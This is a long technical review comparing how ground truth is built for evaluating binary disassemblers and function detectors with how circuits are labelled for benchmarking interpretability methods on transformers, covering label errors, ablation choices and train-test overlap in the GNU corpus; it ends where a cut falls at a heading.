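Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Truth for Binary Disassembly is Not Easy*, sorted earlier researchers' methods for getting the right answer into five kinds: manual labeling, another disassembler's output, intermediate compiler output, symbols and debug data, and tracing the compilation. They compared the methods on coverage (how much of the right answer the labels include), precision (how many of the labels are right) and scope (which tasks and binaries the method can handle). They found many of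 the methods unsuitable and concluded that tracing the compilation works best.

Manual labeling is too slow for a large collection, but it can fill gaps. In an influential 2016 study, Andriesse and colleagues manually analyzed only the bytes that their automatic method had left undecided, according to *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (Li, Woo and Jia, 2020). Li and colleagues avoided manual analysis entirely because they expected their benchmark to change and didn't want to repeat the work each time. Manual labels can also bias results, according to topicsec's *Ground Truth for Binary Disassembly is Not Easy*, a reading group's review of Pang and colleagues' paper.

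Using another disassembler as the reference is much quicker and doesn't require source code, so researchers can label a wide range of binaries this way. But the labels contain all of that disassembler's mistakes. Researchers usually use IDA Pro, a popular commercial tool. They sometimes run it on unstripped binaries, where it can use the symbol table and debug data, and treat the result as correct.

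Alves-Foss and Venugopal show how this can fail. They compiled objdump and ran IDA Pro on the binary. One function uses a jump table, a list of addresses, to choose where to continue. IDA Pro couldn't resolve the jump's destination and treated the jump as the end of the function. It then reported two new functions further on and left the instructions between them outside any function. IDA Pro made these errors even though the binary contained full debug data with the function's correct start and length.

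If IDA Pro's output were the ground truth, this function would have three starts. A tool that correctly reported one start would seem to have missed two, while a tool that repeated IDA Pro's mistakes would get a perfect score. Alves-Foss and Venugopal are most concerned about machine learning, where researchers may train a model on IDA Pro's output and then test it against more of that output, so that a high score shows the model has learned to match IDA Pro.

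These errors are not very common, but as Li and colleagues point out, disassemblers are now so accurate on many binaries that ranking them reliably requires almost perfect labels. In a test on about 57,000 unstripped binaries, IDA Pro's list of function starts differed from the symbol table's for 19% of the binaries. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported starts that are correct with the share of true starts that the tool reports, fell below 96% for only 1% of them. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, generally did better but also missed some functions that were in the symbol table. One of these, `yyalloc`, consists of a single jump to the system's memory allocator.

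A similar circularity can arise in interpretability, although this too is an inference. If a researcher uses a circuit that people found by ablation to score an automatic method that also relies on ablation, the two results may agree because both miss the same things.

### Labels from ordinary compiler output

Li and colleagues took their labels from listing files, which most compilers can produce. A listing file gives the size of every instruction and its distance from the start of its function. The symbol table gives the function's address, and adding the distance to that address gives the address of the instruction.

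In this way they labeled 879 binaries from 15 projects, built with four families of compilers. The method works with closed-source compilers such as Intel's and Microsoft's, which researchers can't modify. It still needed several corrections:

- Some instructions have more than one encoding. A short jump can store its distance in one byte or in four, and the assembler that made the binary may choose differently from the one that made the listing. Every later address in the function is then wrong. Li and colleagues compared the listing with the binary, replaced the first instruction that differed with the actual bytes, and repeated this until the two agreed.
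- Intel's compiler sometimes writes an instruction as raw data. The listing then doesn't identify it as an instruction, so a disassembler that reads it correctly appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues followed the program's control flow to find such instructions and marked them as optional. They still missed some that can only be reached through a jump table or a similar computed jump.
- Two functions in a program can have the same name and different contents. Li and colleagues matched each one to its listing by comparing the bytes.

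They also checked automatically that every instruction in the final listings matched one in the labels. This uncovered errors in their own system and two bugs in the GNU assembler.

The labels cover only padding and instructions that come from the program's own source code. They leave out libraries built into the binary and startup code the compiler adds. The method also can't handle link-time optimization, in which the compiler keeps changing the code after it has produced the listings.

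These gaps can affect scores. A linear-sweep disassembler reads the code from beginning to end and can't skip data, so it should fail wherever data sits among the instructions. Yet on Li and colleagues' Linux binaries, linear sweep matched the labels perfectly. Some of the binaries from Intel's compiler did have data among their instructions, but only in library functions, which had no labels. The perfect score therefore depends partly on those functions being unlabeled.

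Symbols and debug data are easier to collect. The symbol table lists functions and global variables, and debug data, usually in the DWARF format, relates the machine code to the source. Alves-Foss and Venugopal consider these a good start because they don't depend on a modified compiler. But their coverage is limited. A symbol table doesn't show which bytes are instructions, and it often omits jump tables. The data can also be misread. Two names may refer to the same function, and the DWARF field for a function's end may hold either an address or a length, which some tools confuse.

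### Recording labels during compilation

OracleGT, the tracing tool that Pang and colleagues extended, collects labels while the compiler is producing the binary. The original version comes from *SoK* (Pang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a study of nine disassemblers on 3,788 binaries. FuturesLab's *OracleGT*, a copy of the tool's source code with documentation, explains how it works with GCC:

1. GCC translates the source into assembly code. The modified version adds a marker at the beginning and end of every function and every basic block, a run of instructions that the processor carries out in order. Other markers identify jump tables and assembly code that a programmer wrote by hand inside the source. For example, `.bbInfo_JMPTBL 35 4` means that a table with 35 entries of 4 bytes each comes next.
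2. The assembler turns the assembly code into bytes. The modified version reads the markers, adds up the length of the instructions in each block, and notes where the block begins.
3. The linker joins separately compiled files into one program, which moves the blocks. The modified version updates all their positions.
4. The tool stores the finished record in an extra section of the binary. Researchers extract it, and a script uses it to list the program's instructions, functions and jump tables.

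The same assembler measures the instructions and makes the binary, so the encodings can't differ as they did in Li and colleagues' method. Clang, another widely used compiler, combines the first two stages, so OracleGT passes the information internally instead of through markers in a text file.

GCC writes its markers last, after it has inlined and split functions. The labels therefore describe the binary as compiled, which is what Alves-Foss and Venugopal recommend, though they don't make this connection. Some readers at topicsec objected that the tool should also record an earlier stage, in which GCC makes large changes to the program's control flow. Recording that stage would help someone trace the binary back to its source, but it matters less for testing a disassembler, because those changes are already present when GCC writes the markers.

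### What the tracing tool missed

A tracing tool can only record what the compiler knows. Programmers sometimes write assembly code themselves, and the compiler passes it on without analyzing it. Pang and colleagues found three kinds of code that OracleGT missed, and topicsec describes how they recovered each of them after compilation:

- Instructions written as data: they reconstructed the possible paths through each function, looked for jumps into regions that OracleGT had labeled as data, and disassembled the code from there.
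- Overlapping instructions: the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. Pang and colleagues looked for jumps into the middle of a known instruction.
- Hand-written jump tables: they searched the data for runs of addresses that point to code, and then tracked values through the program to find the instructions that use each run as a table.

They then used both the old labels and the corrected ones to measure how accurately six disassemblers recover jump tables from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. With the corrected labels, most of the tools were less accurate, but IDA Pro was considerably more accurate and Radare2 stayed about the same.

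A missing label can change a score in either direction, which probably explains these results. When a real jump table has no label, the test counts a false alarm against a tool that finds it and no error against a tool that misses it. Adding the label therefore raises the scores of tools that found the table and lowers the scores of those that didn't. Incomplete labels can rank tools in the wrong order, as well as raise or lower all their scores.

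Errors in labels also affect tools that learn from them. The *Artifact Appendix* by Pang and colleagues describes tests of XDA, a neural network that finds instructions, with different sets of ground truth. According to topicsec, incomplete or imperfect labels measurably affected the accuracy of trained models.

The corrected tool still has gaps. According to *x86-sok*, a user's tutorial, the tool has no labels for some code that the linker adds, and the scoring scripts skip this code. In the tutorial's example, the scripts leave out the startup function `__libc_csu_init` and give objdump a perfect score on the remaining 108 instructions. The tutorial also warns that function and block boundaries follow the compilers' own definitions. The topicsec readers weren't convinced that OracleGT's labels are always better than a careful person's, and wanted Pang and colleagues to show this directly.

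Alves-Foss and Venugopal object to modified compilers in general, because a modification works only for the compiler it was written for and may fail on the next version. They would rather improve the use of symbols and debug data. OracleGT supports GCC and Clang, and Pang and colleagues extended it from Intel-type processors to ARM and MIPS, with a dataset of nearly 10,000 binaries. But it doesn't support Intel's compiler, which produced both `fix_syms` and `integer_constant`. For Windows binaries, *SoK* instead used debug data, compiler options and some manual analysis.

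Someone building a benchmark can choose a supported compiler, so this objection affects which binaries the results apply to, not whether the labels are correct. Testing a tool on code from GCC and Clang doesn't show how it handles the double entry points and specialized copies that Intel's compiler makes.

### Checks that need no source code

People usually use a disassembler because they don't have the source code, so they don't have the compiler's records either. Two groups have looked for ways to find disassembly errors without either.

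*DSV* (An, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2022) tests whether a disassembler's output can be turned back into the original bytes. Its tool starts where the program starts and follows every path it finds possible, including both sides of a branch when it can't determine which would be taken. At each instruction, it translates the disassembler's output back into bytes and compares them with those in the binary.

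A strict byte comparison would reject some correct answers, because an instruction can have several encodings. For example, objdump correctly reads `0f 1f 44 00 00` as an instruction that does nothing, but the assembler translates this back into a shorter encoding, `0f 1f 04 00`. DSV therefore disassembles the new bytes, removes differences in notation, and accepts the result if the two readings match. The same disassembler produces both readings, so this step isn't fully independent of the tool under test. An and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume, and can't prove, that an instruction that passes is correct.

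They applied DSV to 102 standard Linux utilities and eight disassemblers, and found problems with all eight. Ghidra sometimes named the wrong register. Hopper, a commercial tool, mistook the first byte of one instruction for data and resumed decoding one byte too late. Most of the output was right, though. For most of the utilities, objdump, IDA Pro and two other tools correctly decoded every instruction that DSV reached.

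DSV's verdict that a disassembly is sound is limited by what DSV can't check and what it assumes. On average, for every 100 instructions it reached, there were about 4 more that it hadn't visited and couldn't show to be unreachable. It doesn't look inside external library functions, so it can miss code that only they call. For example, it treats `close_stdout` as unreachable, though that function runs when a program exits. DSV also assumes that a program's path never depends on the particular memory addresses it receives.

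Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, rely on execution alone. Their tool, TraceBin, runs the program and records every instruction the processor carries out and its address. A disassembler has made an error if it shows a different instruction, or none, at one of these addresses. The tool records each instruction only once, which keeps the record small. One test program carries out about 91 billion instructions in a run, but its binary contains only about 690,000.

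Wijayadi and colleagues tested five disassemblers on 40 programs from the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set for measuring computer performance, with each program compiled in several ways. No tool that follows a program's control flow was best in every case, and the ranking could change with the compiler settings. On `perlbench`, Radare2 made 13,869 errors and Ghidra none without optimization, but with heavy optimization Radare2 made 9 and Ghidra 7,016. A tool's average performance over many programs is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular binary.

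Every error that TraceBin reports is real, but TraceBin can only check code that runs. The benchmark's standard inputs ran 47.5% of the programs' code on average, and only 9.1% of `imagick`, an image-processing program. More runs can cover more code. Wijayadi and colleagues raised the number of recorded instructions for the compression program `rar` from 3,800 to 22,000 by combining runs with different options.

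TraceBin also doesn't penalize a disassembler for reporting instructions that don't exist. It found no errors by objdump in the main test, which is good evidence that objdump recovers the code that runs, but not that it avoids mistaking data for code.

I infer that interventions on a neural network have a similar limit, because a component that doesn't affect the output on the inputs a researcher tries may still affect it on others.

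## Is the labelled circuit the one the network uses?

A compiled transformer gets its weights and its labels from the same program, so the two should agree. A semi-synthetic transformer is trained to implement the labelled circuit, but the training may have failed. Labels are least certain for circuits found in existing models, because nobody chose the mechanism and the label is only the analysts' conclusion.

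### Choosing what to label

Even a correct label depends on the unit the builder chose. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the labelled circuit consists of MLP 1, one attention head, treated as a single unit, and the connection between them. Position numbers determine where the head attends, and the output of MLP 1 affects only what it copies. Finer labels would therefore count a connection from MLP 1 to the head's queries as an error, but the coarser labels can't distinguish it from the correct connection. A different kind of label would name the one dimension of the residual stream, out of 14, that carries the output of MLP 1.

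InterpBench labels whole heads, so when Gupta and colleagues scored methods that report queries, keys and values separately, they counted a head as found if the method reported any part of it.

The builder also has to decide whether an inactive component belongs to the circuit. InterpBench's circuit for returning the input unchanged includes a component whose activation can be swapped with no effect. Labels taken from the program include this component, but labels based on interventions would leave it out. Binaries raise a similar question, although the parallel is an inference. Intel's compiler made a fifth version of `integer_constant` that no call reaches, and it still counts as a function under the rule of labeling the binary as compiled.

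The choice of unit matters in language models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single MLP neurons. The component-level circuits were consistent across examples of the same task, but ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Most of these circuits contained largely the same MLP layers. The neuron-level circuits differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

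### What a perfect intervention score establishes

The 16 main program-based models in InterpBench had 100% interchange intervention accuracy on 4,000 to 24,000 randomly sampled held-out inputs, depending on the task.

If a network failed on a fraction p of such cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. With no failures in 4,000 tests, a failure rate above 0.075% is therefore unlikely. This calculation treats each held-out input as an independent test and applies only to inputs from the same random generator.

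A perfect score also doesn't establish what each component computes. In `frac_prevs`, MLP 1 should mark each "x" with a 1. It could instead just copy each token into spare dimensions, and the attention head could pick out the dimension for "x" when it reads the copy. Replacing MLP 1's activation with one from another input would still change the answer exactly as the program predicts, because the head would count the x's in that input. MLP 1 would be correctly labelled as part of the circuit, but the head would do the comparison with "x".

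Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy doesn't directly check internal representations. They propose four conditions, which they adapted from a method for analyzing programs. An explanation must be a program with as many steps as the network, together with a function α that decodes the network's activations into the program's values. Their first condition is

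$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

Here t≤i is the network up to step i, h≤i is the program up to the same step, and D is the distribution of inputs. The first condition requires that decoding the network's activations after any step almost always gives the program's value at that step. The second makes the same comparison for each step separately. The other two require that the output rarely changes when part of the network is replaced with the matching part of the program.

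Checking each step separately isn't enough, because errors can add up. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 10%. Whether an explanation meets the conditions also depends on the division into steps and the distribution of inputs. Decoding wouldn't expose the imagined network above, since anyone can tell from a copy of a token whether the token is "x".

### Components that matter only when set to zero

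Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with swaps and then checked the labels with two other kinds of ablation. Like swapping, replacing the activation of a component outside the labelled circuit with its average had almost no effect. Setting the activation to zero changed some outputs in half of the 16 main tasks. The table gives the share of outputs that changed in three of these tasks.

| Task | Component | Swapped | Set to average | Set to zero |
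|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | Outside, largest effect | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | Outside, largest effect | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam detection | Outside, largest effect | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Spam detection | Inside the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |

Gupta and colleagues say the labels may not be entirely true, or zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe.

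Constant contributions could explain much of the difference, because setting a component to zero removes a constant that swapping and averaging leave in place. Consistent with this, most of the components outside the circuit with large effects had small activations that varied little. The network needs such a constant to reach the right number, but the constant contributes nothing to the differences between inputs. Whether the component belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether the circuit should explain the output itself or only how it changes between inputs.

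The spam detector is evidence for the second reading. Swapping the circuit's own components changed every output, but zeroing them changed none, so zero ablation misses components that matter in this task. Constants may not explain everything, though. Gupta and colleagues say they don't yet understand the role of the last MLP in a word-counting model, which is outside the circuit but affects 11% of outputs when set to zero.

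A more demanding test is to ablate all the outside components together, as researchers do when they measure faithfulness. When the components were replaced with averages, accuracy on the 14 tasks with categorical answers ranged from 63% to 100%, and stayed at 100% on only two. On `frac_prevs`, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and only 84% were within 0.25, a generous tolerance for a fraction between 0 and 1. So a circuit can pass every test on single components and still fail the usual test of faithfulness.

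Gupta and colleagues attribute these drops to the unusual activations caused by ablating many components at once. Another possible cause is that components outside the circuit had learned to compensate for each other, which the training of the later models discourages. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of those later models by replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the same answer as the intact model in 97.3% to 100% of cases. This suggests that the later labels are better, but the two tests used different models and different types of ablation, so we can't tell which explains the better results.

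### From components to connections

Geng and colleagues also found a problem with InterpBench's edge labels. The benchmark lists the edges (connections between components) in each circuit, but its evaluation code keeps or ablates whole components. When the code keeps a component, every later component can still read its output from the residual stream. Geng and colleagues instead kept only the listed edges, which could remove some of these contributions and change what the circuit computed.

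They therefore kept every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit. For task 113, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. The smallest of their ten circuits grew from 10 edges to 72. On all ten, the converted circuit gave the same answers as the original at every position they scored, whether they replaced everything outside the circuit with resampled values, averages or zeros. They left out the model for the indirect-object task because they couldn't resolve its conversion.

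The gap probably comes from how SIIT trains these networks, though this is an inference. Its interventions replace a component's entire output, which changes the input of every later component at once. Training therefore checks that the right component carries the information, but not which later components read it. The 30 edges describe the program's wiring, and the trained network may use others as well. The 587 edges preserve the computation but probably include many that carry nothing useful. If a method reports an edge outside the 30, that edge may be an error or one that the network uses.

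The same choice has large effects in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the edges a method had selected with keeping all outgoing edges of the components where those edges start. Keeping them all raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This rule matches what training enforced in InterpBench, but when a method claims to have found particular connections, the rule also gives it credit for connections it rejected.

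### Two explanations of one small network

Some networks have more than one explanation that fits, like the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. They also trained other small networks on logic gates. As they widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of ways to read a network's circuits as logic gates rose from 38 to 910,000. They also started from an algorithm and counted the places where the network might carry it out, and the median rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one such place.

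An even smaller network, invented here for illustration, shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = A + B, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ A + B - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

An output above ½ counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
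| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron is above ½ when at least one input is 1, so it can stand for "A or B". The second can stand for "A and B". One explanation is that the network outputs 1 when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another is that it outputs 1 when the two statements have different truth values. Both explanations give the correct output for all four input pairs. They differ only when "A and B" is true and "A or B" is false, which no input pair can produce.

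An interchange intervention can produce it. If we run the network on 0, 0 but take h₂ from its run on 1, 1, the output is 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. The first explanation predicts this 0, but the second predicts 1.

No swap of hidden neurons can distinguish certain other pairs of explanations. For example, the second neuron might compute "A and B" or "not (not A or not B)". These formulas have the same value on every input, and the network has no separate part for the intermediate steps.

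Both kinds of ambiguity affect how to interpret the large counts. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of one XOR circuit. These use only six sets of cut-off points between 0 and 1, with four readings for each set. The four readings in a set assign the same values to every neuron on the test data, so they can differ only on combinations of values that those data never produce. An intervention might eliminate some of them, but interventions don't always leave one answer. Both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested on the first XOR network passed the intervention tests perfectly.

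### When different circuits do the same work

The reply that an explanation need not be unique is strongest when the alternatives predict the same results, including the results of interventions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The reply applies to the two formulas for "A and B" but not to the explanation that failed the swap. Anyone who relies on it has to specify the interventions for which the explanations must predict the same results.

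Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence for the reply from real language models. In their task, the model sees a sequence of tokens twice, the second time without the last token, and has to supply that token. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. For each band and the control, they ran an automatic method called ACDC three times on each of five models. ACDC goes through connections one by one and removes those whose removal has little effect. The 75 circuits looked specialized, but a circuit's band-specific connections usually helped on other bands too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most bands shared kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

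They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure found the difference in all six networks. The negative result on token frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to an insensitive test, although their circuits don't distinguish token positions or features within a component.

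In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then deliberately searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Each chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero.

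Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation, and argue that both circuits support the task in normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though almost all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A circuit that can do the task alone may therefore not be an independent mechanism in the intact model.

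Chen and colleagues also criticize tests based on Tracr and InterpBench for assuming that each task has one correct circuit. This objection is weaker for built networks than for GPT-2. In a compiled transformer, components outside the circuit contribute little or nothing, and SIIT trains the components outside its circuit not to affect the answer. Both methods make an alternative circuit with different components less likely, but SIIT does not rule out one that connects the same components differently.

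### Circuits found by people

The best-known reference circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task. Gupta and colleagues measured, on 10,000 examples, how often swapping each component's activation changed the model's answer. On average, the answer changed 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside it, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. The low averages may be partly due to backup heads.

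The first MLP layer is a more serious problem. Swapping its activation changed 99.9% of answers, but Wang and colleagues didn't study it, and the ACDC paper's ground-truth circuit leaves it out. A method that reported this layer would therefore be charged with a false positive, even though the model can hardly do the task without it.

Other human-found circuits vary widely in quality. Geng and colleagues tested four of them by resample-ablating everything outside each circuit. The indirect-object circuit gave the intact model's answer 99% of the time, and a circuit for completing acronyms did so 88% of the time. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions did so only 34% of the time. Three of the four automatic methods they tried found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average, with the best at 37%. If a benchmark used the human circuit as its answer,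 a method could lose points for the edges that made its circuit better.

Grading one disassembler against IDA Pro carries the same risk, although researchers can check IDA Pro against a compiler's record (this comparison is an inference). When an automatic method disagrees with the circuit that people identified in GPT-2, researchers can test both circuits with more interventions, but they have no such record to check them against.

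A circuit that matches the intact model better isn't necessarily the right one. InterpBench's builders know which components they trained to do each model's task. Yet on nine of the ten InterpBench models, circuits found by EAP-IG, a method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients, matched the model's answers more often on average than the labeled circuit of the same size.

### How prompts and comparisons change the answer

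The circuit that human analysts find also depends on the prompts they use. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that the indirect-object task needs a second, altered prompt to supply replacement activations. Different heads can appear necessary depending on whether the analysts alter the prompt by swapping the two names or by changing the sentence template. The model's behaviour alone can't show which alteration reveals the mechanism.

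In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the effect of prompts by making several versions of four tasks. The versions differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, for example in whether sentences mentioned two people or three. For each pair of versions, they found a circuit on one and measured its faithfulness on the other, counting a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded random variation between samples.

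Of 136 pairs across three language models, only 43 transferred in both directions. Another 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs transferred in one direction and one in neither. "The indirect-object circuit" is therefore better understood as a circuit for particular kinds of sentence.

A one-way result is hard to interpret because one version may use everything the other uses and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that overlap. These results don't contradict those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied only how common the tokens were. Some changes to a prompt seem to alter the circuit's structure but not its function, while others alter both. Unlike comparing lists of edges, testing each circuit on the other's prompts can distinguish these cases.

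A circuit can be faithful because it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Of the mixed circuit's edges, about 15% were shared only with the arithmetic circuit and 55% only with the circuit found on boxes alone. Analysts who used such a circuit as the label for one task would label the parts of two mechanisms as one mechanism.

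The method of comparing circuits can introduce another error. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They ranked attention heads by their number of connections and took the top ten in each model. On proofs that both models solved, the overlap was 0.666, where 1 means the sets are identical. But many heads tied, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and connection counts were unchanged.

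Comparing groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by the same scores. A high overlap can be just as uninformative. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model gave an overlap of about 0.8, but at 75% sparsity the random baseline was 0.75 to 0.77.

Sheng and Fu, who were comparing two trained models, recommend that researchers report which type of circuit they extracted, the rule and threshold they used, how they broke ties and what overlap they would expect by chance. The same details matter when a benchmark compares a method's circuit with a labeled one. A rule that breaks ties by position in a list could reward a method for finding components that happen to come first.

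## How did a standard function-detection benchmark mislead its field?

Even with correct labels, researchers learn little from a test if its cases are too easy or too similar to ones the tool has already seen. From 2014, most researchers working on function detection used the same collection of GNU utilities, the standard command-line programs on Linux. Many functions in the collection are copies of each other, so a tool trained on one part could do well on the rest largely by memorization.

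### How the GNU corpus became the standard

Much of binary analysis depends on first finding the functions in a stripped binary. *Padding Matters* (2025), a presentation on function detection, cites a survey in which 30 of 61 methods for comparing binaries work function by function.

*BYTEWEIGHT* (Bao, Burket and colleagues, 2014) introduced the ByteWeight detector, which stores the opening bytes or instructions of its training functions in a tree. Each path from the root is a sequence, weighted by how likely it is to start a function. In the paper's tests, ByteWeight misidentified 43,992 functions and IDA Pro misidentified 459,247.

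Bao and colleagues also released their test corpus of about 2,200 binaries. Its GNU part comes from 129 programs: 104 from coreutils (commands for everyday tasks such as listing files), 16 from binutils (tools for handling binaries) and 9 from findutils (tools for searching files). Each program appears several times, compiled with different settings.

In 2021, Koo, Park and Kim, in *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem*, compared eight detectors. They found that every later one except Nucleus had used the GNU corpus, sometimes with other programs added. The published F1 scores for finding function starts ranged from 0.929 to 0.997. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

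$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here TP counts correct reports, FP false alarms and FN missed functions.

Koo and colleagues accept these results as accurate and reproducible, but question whether they mean function detection is nearly solved. The Nucleus paper had already warned in 2017, after a limited check, that the GNU corpus was biased, and Koo and colleagues went on to measure the bias.

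### The same functions in training and testing

Koo and colleagues examined the corpus's 64-bit GCC binaries, which contain about 146,000 functions. ByteWeight normalizes each function's instructions before training, replacing constants and jump and call destinations with generic placeholders. After normalization, only 17,600 distinct functions (12.1%) remained, each occurring about eight times on average.

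Bao and colleagues had divided the binaries into ten groups, trained ByteWeight on nine and tested it on the tenth, with each group taking a turn as the test set. When the ninth group was the test set, 91.4% of its 20,680 functions also appeared in the training set. (Koo and colleagues print the number of repeated functions as 19,800, but 91.4% is about 18,900.)

A detector that recognized every function it saw in training, found no others and raised no false alarms would have 91.4% recall and 100% precision on this split, giving an F1 score of 95.5%. A detector could therefore score within the published range without learning anything general about functions.

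Much of the repetition comes from a shared library. More than a hundred coreutils binaries include code from `libcoreutils.a`, which contains 776 functions in 257 object files (each compiled from one source file). If a program needs one function, the linker copies in the whole object file that contains it. Even `yes`, which only prints a string repeatedly until someone stops it, has 98 functions from 16 object files when compiled with light optimization.

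Normalization adds to the repetition by making different functions identical. The program `ar` has a function that records a line number, and `as` has one that sets an option for reading register names. Both store their single argument in a global variable, and their instructions differ only in the variable's address. Koo and colleagues found 16 functions with this normalized form in six binaries.

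The way the corpus was split probably made the overlap worse, though Koo and colleagues don't discuss this. The ten groups contain 516 files, which matches 129 programs at four optimization levels. Several groups have an odd number of files, so some programs must have versions in more than one group. Any function that compiles to the same code at two levels could then appear in both training and test sets.

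A high score on this corpus is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on programs it wasn't trained on. Repetition can be realistic, because programs outside the corpus share libraries too. Someone who only analyzes GNU utilities might also reasonably want a detector that has memorized them.

The same problem can affect tests on networks with known circuits, though this is an inference. Many InterpBench models share a circuit. If a researcher trained a circuit-finding method on some of these models and tested it on the others without removing repeated circuits, the method could score well by memorizing circuits.

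### What happened on other programs

Koo and colleagues built a new corpus from 16 programs in the SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks, including a compiler, a Perl interpreter and a video encoder. They added the web server nginx, the file server vsftpd and two OpenSSL encryption libraries, and compiled everything with GCC and Clang at four optimization levels. Two programs didn't compile with Clang, which left 152 binaries with 796,000 functions, compared with 446,000 functions in the full GNU corpus.

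They took several steps to limit repetition. Many SPEC programs come in two versions, one for measuring speed and one for throughput, and they used only the throughput versions because the two share many functions. When they trained on the SPEC programs and tested on the other software, only 753 of the 80,500 test functions (0.9%) also appeared in the training data.

ByteWeight's reported F1 score on 64-bit Linux binaries was 98.8%, but the released model scored 61.7% on the new GCC binaries. Retraining it on SPEC programs took Koo and colleagues about a week and raised its score to 78.0%. The table gives F1 scores in percent on GCC binaries. The retrained ByteWeight crashed on three binaries, so its column excludes them.

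| Optimization | ByteWeight as released | ByteWeight retrained | IDA Pro | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Light (O1) | 51.3 | 69.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Standard (O2) | 33.5 | 67.0 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| Heavy (O3) | 33.7 | 64.7 | 84.3 | 98.5 |
| All | 61.7 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

The released model still did well on unoptimized code, where functions begin in a recognizable way. On code with standard optimization, it found 31,833 of 107,673 function starts and raised 50,604 false alarms.

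The fall from 98.8% to 61.7% can't be attributed to repeated functions alone, because the new programs are also larger and more varied, and Koo and colleagues compiled them with a version of GCC released after ByteWeight. A more direct test would score ByteWeight on only the 8.6% of GNU test functions that were absent from its training set.

The score of 78.0% is also uncertain. Koo and colleagues tested the retrained model partly by dividing the SPEC binaries into ten groups, and their overlap figure of 0.9% doesn't cover repetition between those groups.

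*SoK*, the study of nine disassemblers, reports much better results for a retrained ByteWeight. On Linux binaries, its average precision and recall were between 96% and 99.7% at every optimization level. Two differences between the studies may explain the gap, though neither study tested this. Of the 3,328 Linux binaries in *SoK*, 2,500 are utilities, many from the same GNU packages that Bao and colleagues used. *SoK* also averages the scores of individual binaries, so a small utility counts as much as a large server, whereas Koo and colleagues count all functions together.

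The two studies do agree that ByteWeight depends heavily on its training programs. *SoK* also tested BAP, an analysis tool that uses ByteWeight with signatures learned in advance. With standard optimization, BAP's recall was 58%, while ByteWeight's was 96% after training on the study's own binaries.

### An accuracy of 99.99%

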